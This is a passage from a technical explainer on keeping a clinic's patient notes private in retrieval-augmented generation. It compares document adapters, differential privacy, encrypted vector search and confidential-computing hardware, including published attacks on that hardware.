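Doc-to-LoRA has a similar advantage because its generator also reads each document only once. For documents of up to 32,000 tokens, Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter in 0.21 seconds, or in 0.55 seconds using a third of the memory. Training an adapter on such a document took 40 seconds with the test question itself, 73 seconds with five generated practice questions, and 465 seconds with 25.

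The same adapter can then be used for every later question about the document. The model needed less than 100 MB of extra memory to answer with the adapter, compared with about 1 GB when it read the text. In the hidden-number test, a text of 128,000 tokens took more than 12 GB, while the adapter took less than 50 MB. Charakorn and colleagues don't report how long the model took to answer from the text, but for a long document the adapter would probably save time overall by the second or third question, even counting the fraction of a second spent generating it.

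Saving this time reduces accuracy, and the loss was large for Doc-to-LoRA on some long documents. Standard RAG can also avoid rereading a long document if the host keeps the document's key-value cache, though this takes more memory. Adapters and vectors therefore suit a clinic whose staff ask dozens of questions about one patient's long file, but help little when a nurse asks one question about three short notes.

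### The size of an adapter

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has a feed-forward network with three weight matrices, and each matrix measures 4,096 by 14,336. A rank-2 adapter needs 2 × (4,096 + 14,336) numbers for each one. For the whole model, with 32 layers, that makes

32 × 3 × 2 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 3,538,944

or about 7 MB at 16 bits per number. Published figures differ because papers count the matrices differently. Su and colleagues give 4.72 MB for the same adapter, but their formula covers only two matrices per layer. Tan and colleagues give 6.73 MB for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about double what three matrices require.

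The table compares storage for a passage of 128 tokens, or about 600 characters.

| Form | One passage | 200,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 KB | 120 MB |
| Eight context vectors of 4,096 numbers | 66 KB | 13 GB |
| Rank-2 adapter | 7 MB | 1.4 TB |

The clinic could fit 1.4 TB on one ordinary disk, but a hospital group with a hundred times as many notes would need 140 TB. Su and colleagues suggest preparing adapters only for popular documents, because about 97% of web pages get no visitors from Google. That suits a public search engine better than a clinic, which can't predict whose note a nurse will need and would have to send any note without an adapter as text.

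An adapter generator avoids the storage problem because the clinic can make each adapter when needed and then delete it. Tan and colleagues replaced 18.66 GB of stored adapters with a 7.71 MB generator. Poly-PRAG instead stores a few shared adapters, which took 218 MB for Llama-3-8B, compared with 24 GB for the separate adapters of one test set. Su, Mo and colleagues say this set has 300 documents, but that would mean 80 MB per adapter, which seems too large, so the 24 GB probably covers many more passages.

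These sizes also matter for privacy, because the adapter is large enough to hold the whole passage. Identifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a 128-token passage needs about 2,200 bits, and the adapter has 57 million bits.

### Sending adapters to the host

Chen and colleagues ran everything on one machine, so their timings include no network delay. If the clinic sent the host three 7 MB adapters for each question, the 21 MB upload would take 1.7 seconds at 100 megabits per second, more than three times as long as standard RAG took to answer. The context vectors for the same three passages would take about 0.02 seconds, and the text would take almost no time.

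The host could keep each adapter after its first use so that the clinic wouldn't have to send it again. But the host would then build up a collection of adapters that it, or anyone who broke into its systems, could attack without hurry. DistilledPRAG's adapters could rarely be reused, because each is made for one question's set of notes.

*FedMosaic* reduces storage and traffic by training one adapter for several similar documents. The paper reports cutting storage by 78.8% to 86.3% and communication by 91.4%. With eight documents per cluster, each document's share of the adapter is 12.67% of a separate adapter's size, and its mask adds about 1%. Traffic falls because the documents that match a question tend to be alike, so they often belong to the same cluster and need only one upload. On ComplexWebQuestions, with clusters of up to five documents, an average of 61% of the top three results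 fell in the same cluster, compared with 35% when documents were grouped at random.

FedMosaic's 91.4% cut in traffic is relative to a version without clusters, not to sending text. A cut of that size would reduce ten 7 MB adapters to about 6 MB in total, which is still around a thousand times the size of the ten passages. Masks for documents that the server rejects add to the traffic.

### Serving many adapters at once

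Hosts keep costs down by processing many customers' requests in one batch. The software stacks the inputs into a single matrix and multiplies it by the model's weights once. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), this works for the shared weights W but not for the adapters, because each customer has a different BA, so the host has to calculate each adapter's contribution separately.

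In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests and raised the number of different adapters from 8 to 128. The time to produce each token rose from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds on Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.72 to 80.04 on Mistral-7B. A 20-token answer from the smaller model would take about one second instead of 0.44. Adapter-based RAG could be slower still, since nearly every question may need its own adapter.

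Part of the slowdown is avoidable. Common serving software reserves enough GPU work for the full batch whenever it runs an adapter, even if only a few requests use it. Li and colleagues sized the work to the requests that needed the adapter, which cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%. They also switched adapters off partway through an answer. With both changes, the host handled up to 3.02 times as many requests, and accuracy fell by a relative average of 2.89%. But they tested adapters for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and an adapter that contains a patient's phone number may still be needed when the model writes the digits.

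*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that mixing adapters of different ranks makes performance so uneven that hosts need extra GPUs to meet their speed targets. Doc-to-LoRA and the Internalizer would produce such a mix, because both raise the rank as documents get longer. An owner could pad every adapter to the same rank, which would also hide each document's length but would make uploads larger.

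Context vectors largely avoid the batching problem, because they enter the model as input and every customer can use the same weights. But vectors and adapters are both tied to one base model, so changing the model means making them all again. Su, Mo and colleagues measured a training time of 15.18 seconds per document for a small model. At that rate, one machine would take about 35 days to retrain 200,000 adapters. A generator as fast as Doc-to-LoRA, which took 0.086 seconds per short passage, would finish in about five hours, but engineers would first have to train a new generator for the new model. With FedMosaic, every institution would have to switch at the same time, because all of them need the same base model as the server.

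## Differential privacy, encryption and protected hardware

When the clinic sends the host an adapter or a few vectors instead of Joan Pettifer's note, there is no proven limit on how much of the note the host can recover. Some of the attacks described earlier recovered very little, but a better one might recover most of it. Differential privacy provides a proven limit, though it suits some uses of the clinic's notes much better than others.

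### What epsilon means for one note

A differentially private system behaves almost the same way whether or not any one record is in its data. Let D be the clinic's collection, D′ the same collection without Joan Pettifer's note, and M a system that includes some randomness. For every set S of possible outputs, the definition requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with D and D′ swapped. The privacy budget ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.0001.

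Suppose S contains every answer that would convince an insurer that the clinic treated Joan Pettifer, and the system would give such an answer 1% of the time without her note. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so her note can raise the probability to at most 2.7% (plus δ). With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the upper limit exceeds 100% and gives her no protection. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) calculates that membership inference can reach an AUC of at most 0.73 at ε = 1, but 0.99995 at ε = 10.

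The bound holds against every attack, including ones no one has invented, because further computation on a private output can't weaken the guarantee. However, three of the five private RAG systems that Zhang reviews mainly operate near ε = 10, and the only reason Zhang could find is that the methods start to be useful there. Attacks on two of these systems at that budget had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.53, down from 0.61 to 0.66 without protection. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks tested, and the guarantee at that budget would allow almost perfect ones.

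### Private answers from 80 documents

Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the definition to the answers of a RAG system. Their method, DP-KSA, lets the model use only words that many documents support:

1. The search returns the 80 most relevant passages. The model answers the question 80 times, reading one passage each time.
2. The system counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word and ranks the words.
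3. It looks for a large drop in the ranking, such as between the fifth and sixth words, and adds random noise to the choice of where to cut.
4. It checks, again with noise, whether the drop is greater than 2. If so, it releases the words above the cut as keywords. Otherwise it releases none.
5. The model answers the question once more, from the keywords alone. If there are no keywords, it answers from memory.

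The threshold is 2 because replacing one passage changes one answer, which moves any word's count by at most 1 and the difference between two counts by at most 2. If the drop is larger than 2, the same words would have had the highest counts without Joan Pettifer's note.

A doctor who asked which symptoms usually bring in new diabetes patients could get a good answer, because "thirst" might appear in 60 of the 80 responses. The nurse's question is about Joan Pettifer's diagnosis, which only one passage gives. A word that depends on that passage has a count of 1, which is too low to pass the check except through noise, so the model would have to guess.

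The published gains are modest. Tang and Wang used 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, with Wikipedia as the collection. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 21.67 out of 100 with no documents, 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA, its F1 rose from 55.12 with no documents to 56.92 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, DP-KSA on Natural Questions was generally no better than using no documents. Larger models made better use of the keywords, and Qwen2.5-32B at ε = 3 nearly matched ordinary RAG. These questions suit the method because Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, whereas a patient's phone number may appear in a single note. The method also runs the model 81 times per question, and the host reads all 80 passages as plain text.

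### How the budget runs out

Those budgets each cover a single answer and add up over repeated questions, so 100 answers at ε = 8 have a combined bound of 800. For the five-question membership attack described earlier, the bound would be 40, which gives no meaningful protection. According to Zhang, more careful accounting barely lowers the total at budgets of 5 to 10 per answer.

*Private-RAG* (2025) avoids this by giving each document its own budget. Every question that matches a document uses up some of it, and when the budget is gone, the system stops retrieving that document, so the total for any document stays fixed however many questions people ask. In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one question. At that setting, Zhang calculates that a document matching 1% of questions has an even chance of lasting about seventy questions, and one matching a quarter of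 questions has an even chance of lasting fewer than three. If the nurse asked about Joan Pettifer in the morning, the note might be unavailable in the afternoon.

Another system, DP-SynRAG, uses its whole privacy budget once, to generate an artificial collection from the real one, choosing each word by a noisy vote among many documents. It answers all later questions from the artificial text, so they use no more of the budget. However, information that belongs to only one patient is unlikely to appear in the artificial text.

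Most of these guarantees also apply per document rather than per person. If Joan Pettifer has twenty notes in the collection, a privacy budget of 10 per document gives her only a bound of 200.

### Adding noise while training an adapter

The usual way to train an adapter privately is DP-SGD. At each training step, it calculates how each example would change the adapter, scales down any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds random noise to the total. No single example can then have much effect on the trained adapter.

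Marek and colleagues tested how well this works using LoRA adapters for a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average AUC of membership inference for the two attackers described earlier, one with a comparison adapter and one with only the base model.

| Training data | Attacker's comparison | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the base model's training data | Similar adapter | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
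| Unlike the base model's training data | Base model | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Like the base model's training data | Similar adapter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Like the base model's training data | Base model | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Even a loose privacy budget of 8 made the weaker attack almost useless, but the stronger one still partly worked. At that budget, data resembling the base model's training data leaked more, even when it was not in that training data, so doctors' shorthand may be safer than ordinary prose.

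At ε = 0.1, Zhang's formula caps the AUC at about 0.525, yet the stronger attack averaged 0.58 on unfamiliar data and reached 0.66 on German Wikipedia. The excess may come from differences between the texts inside and outside the training set, or from reporting the best of several attack settings.

### Why one note can't have a private adapter

DP-SGD works when an adapter is trained on thousands of examples, because the adapter can keep what the examples share and lose what is specific to each. Parametric RAG trains each adapter on one document to capture what is specific to that document, which is the kind of detail DP-SGD suppresses.

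Joan Pettifer's phone number, with its 10,000 possible endings, shows how much is lost. Treat two notes as neighbours if they differ only in the last four digits, and suppose that a model with the adapter gives the right digits with probability p. Differential privacy then requires an adapter made from any of the other 9,999 notes to give the same digits with probability at least p/e^ε. For a given note, the probabilities of all the possible endings add up to at most 1, so on average

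p + 9,999 × p/e^ε ≤ 1, which gives p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + 9,999)

Ignoring δ, the nurse would get the right digits at most 0.03% of the time at ε = 1, 23% at ε = 8 and 69% at ε = 10. The same limits apply to the host, which queries the same model, so no setting gives the nurse a reliable phone number while keeping it from the host.

The adapter generators described earlier add no noise, so they have no differential privacy guarantee at any ε. A generator always makes the same adapter from the same note, and that adapter would almost certainly never appear without the note. Zhang makes this argument about systems that show users their sources. Such a system can't show a document that isn't in its collection, so differential privacy allows it to show a document that is there with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε. Ordinary context vectors have the same problem as the adapters.

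A clinic could still train an adapter with differential privacy on its whole collection, to teach it how doctors write or which symptoms go together, and supply the facts about Joan Pettifer some other way.

### Searching encrypted vectors

Encryption is a better fit for the index operator, who has to compare vectors but doesn't need to know what they mean. The 2026 scheme mentioned earlier, *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, multiplies each vector e by a secret number s and adds a small random vector λ:

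e′ = s × e + λ

The length of λ is at most 3sβ/8 for stored notes and sβ/8 for questions. If a question is nearer to one note than to another by more than β, the encrypted vectors keep that order. Otherwise, the search might confuse the two notes.

With s = 3 and β = 0.2, the values used in the tests, λ has a length of at most 0.225 for a note and 0.075 for a question. If the question lies 0.5 from Joan Pettifer's note and 0.8 from Martin Oakes's, scaling makes these distances 1.5 and 2.4, and the noise can change each by up to 0.3. Her note is then at most 1.8 away and his at least 2.1, so hers still ranks first. Distances between two stored notes carry more noise, which makes it harder for the operator to work out which patients are alike.

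One GPU encrypted 2,339 vectors a second, so encrypting the vectors for 200,000 notes would take about a minute and a half. The clinic can also hide which notes it wants by adding noise to the question and requesting extra results. To find the best five among 100,000 notes, it then has to fetch 58 to 258 of them, depending on the noise, and decrypt and re-rank them locally.

Encryption cut vec2text's BLEU score from 83 to 12, but the reconstructions still had a word-overlap F1 of 0.49, and vec2text is easily confused by noise. The secret number s offers little protection if the encoder gives every vector a length of 1, because every encrypted vector then has a length close to s. The operator can estimate s from those lengths and divide by it, which leaves noise of length 0.075. GEIA and ZSinvert withstood about four times as much noise in the tests described earlier, so they would probably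 work here too.

Homomorphic encryption is more secure but much slower. *RemoteRAG* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a partial form that can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, which is enough to calculate a dot product when one of the vectors is known. The user first sends a noisy version of the question's vector, which the cloud uses to pick a shortlist. The cloud then calculates exact distances for the shortlist from an encrypted version of the vector, and only the user can decrypt the results. Searching a million documents took 0.67 seconds and 46.66 KB of traffic, compared with 2.72 hours and 1.43 GB without the shortlist. However, RemoteRAG protects the question but not the documents, which the cloud holds in plain text. It would suit a clinic searching someone else's medical library, but not one uploading its own notes.

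A scheme that encrypts both sides can still leak information through the search itself. Liu and colleagues cite an attack from *PRAG* in which a server recovered 18.3% of the links between documents by watching which links a search followed from one stored vector to the next. Disguising the path reduced this to 6.8% but also lowered search quality somewhat. Palanisamy and colleagues rate encrypted search as very high in overhead and low in readiness for use.

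None of this changes what the host and the users can learn, because the model still reads the decrypted passages as text. The encryption scheme of Zhou and colleagues decrypts the user's entire private collection before each search, so anyone with access to the decrypting machine's memory at that point could read all of it.

### Memory that the host can't read

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, with keys that the machine's owner doesn't have. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to its GPUs. If the host ran the language model this way, the clinic would use it as follows:

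1. The host starts a protected virtual machine containing the model and its software.
2. The chips produce a signed record of the software that was loaded, a step called attestation.
3. The clinic's computer checks the signature and compares the record with the software it expects.
4. The clinic sends the nurse's question and the retrieved notes over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.
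5. The model reads the notes as ordinary text and sends back an encrypted answer.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) say that confidential computing protects the prompt, the answer, the key-value cache and the model's weights on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. They ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, protection reduced output by less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. It also used 700 MB of memory per GPU.

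Standard software performed much worse, with losses of 30% to 40% in some settings. Every task the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection because the command channel is encrypted. In a test that sent 181 separate tasks for each step of an answer, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection. Combining the tasks into one reduced this to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test security. For the older H100 GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users and recommends that hosts measure the performance loss separately for each model.

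The index can run in protected memory too. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a complete search pipeline, including the database, ran 6% to 7% slower inside TDX than outside it. A clinic could therefore hide its notes from both companies without changing how the search or the model works.

### Attacks on protected hardware

Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly. TEE.fail, reported in October 2025, is a device that costs less than $1,000 and records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Researchers used it to extract secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP machines, including the keys that sign attestation records. An attacker with those keys can run a model on an unprotected Nvidia GPU while the customer's checks still pass. The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, but the host already has that.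 SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that can be installed in minutes and drops some memory writes. The processor then reads old data and doesn't detect the problem, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The researchers used this to forge attestation records on TDX.

Other attacks need no extra hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) targets the start-up of SEV-SNP, when the security processor sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. The attack diverts the security processor's writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the real table stays empty, so the host's software can read and change the protected memory. *SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors that recovers data a protected virtual machine has left in the cache.

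The connection between the customer and the protected server is also a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a customer checks a genuine server but sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

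### Protected hardware or adapters

Protected hardware has advantages over adapters for hiding text from the host. The model still reads the text, so answers lose no accuracy. With well-configured software, they are only a few percent slower. Adapters lose accuracy on new facts, and they answered more slowly in the four-system comparison described earlier. The hardware also hides the nurse's question and the answer, which adapters leave in plain text, and the clinic doesn't need a copy of the model's weights.

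A host can query an adapter without the clinic knowing. To get Joan Pettifer's diagnosis from protected hardware, the host must tamper with a server or its low-level software, which is harder to pass off as routine. But a successful attack on the hardware reveals the whole note word for word, while an attack on an adapter may miss some of it. Protected hardware is therefore better suited to a clinic worried about curious employees, intruders or careless logging than to one that expects its host to attack it deliberately.

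The clinic could also run adapters inside protected hardware, so that a successful attack would expose weights instead of sentences. But it would then have to pay for the hardware and accept the lower accuracy of adapters, and an attacker could still query a stolen adapter.

Neither approach prevents leaks to users, because the model has to answer them. The table shows how each defence affects the three exposures in the clinic's system.

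| Defence | Host of the model | Users | Index operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters or context vectors, with the search on the clinic's machines | Keeps the wording out of the prompt, but the host can ask for the facts | Makes copying harder, but facts still come out | Not needed |
| Differential privacy on answers | No effect | Limits what answers reveal about any one note, until the budget runs out | No effect |
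| Differentially private adapter trained on the whole collection | Limits what the adapter reveals about any one note | Limits it for users too, but the model can't answer about individual patients | No effect |
| Distance-preserving encryption | No effect | No effect | Hides the text, and makes vectors harder to invert |
| Homomorphic search, as in RemoteRAG | No effect | No effect | Hides the question but not the notes |
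| Protected hardware | Hides notes, questions and answers unless someone breaks the hardware | No effect | Same protection if the index also runs inside it |
| Access rules in the search | No effect | Stop people without permission | No effect |
| Filters against copying | No effect | Stop long quotations but let short facts through | No effect |
| Removing identifying details before upload | Hides what the clinic removes | Hides what the clinic removes | Hides what the clinic removes, but searches may miss notes |
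| Running the model on site | Removes the outside host | No effect | No effect unless the clinic runs the index too |
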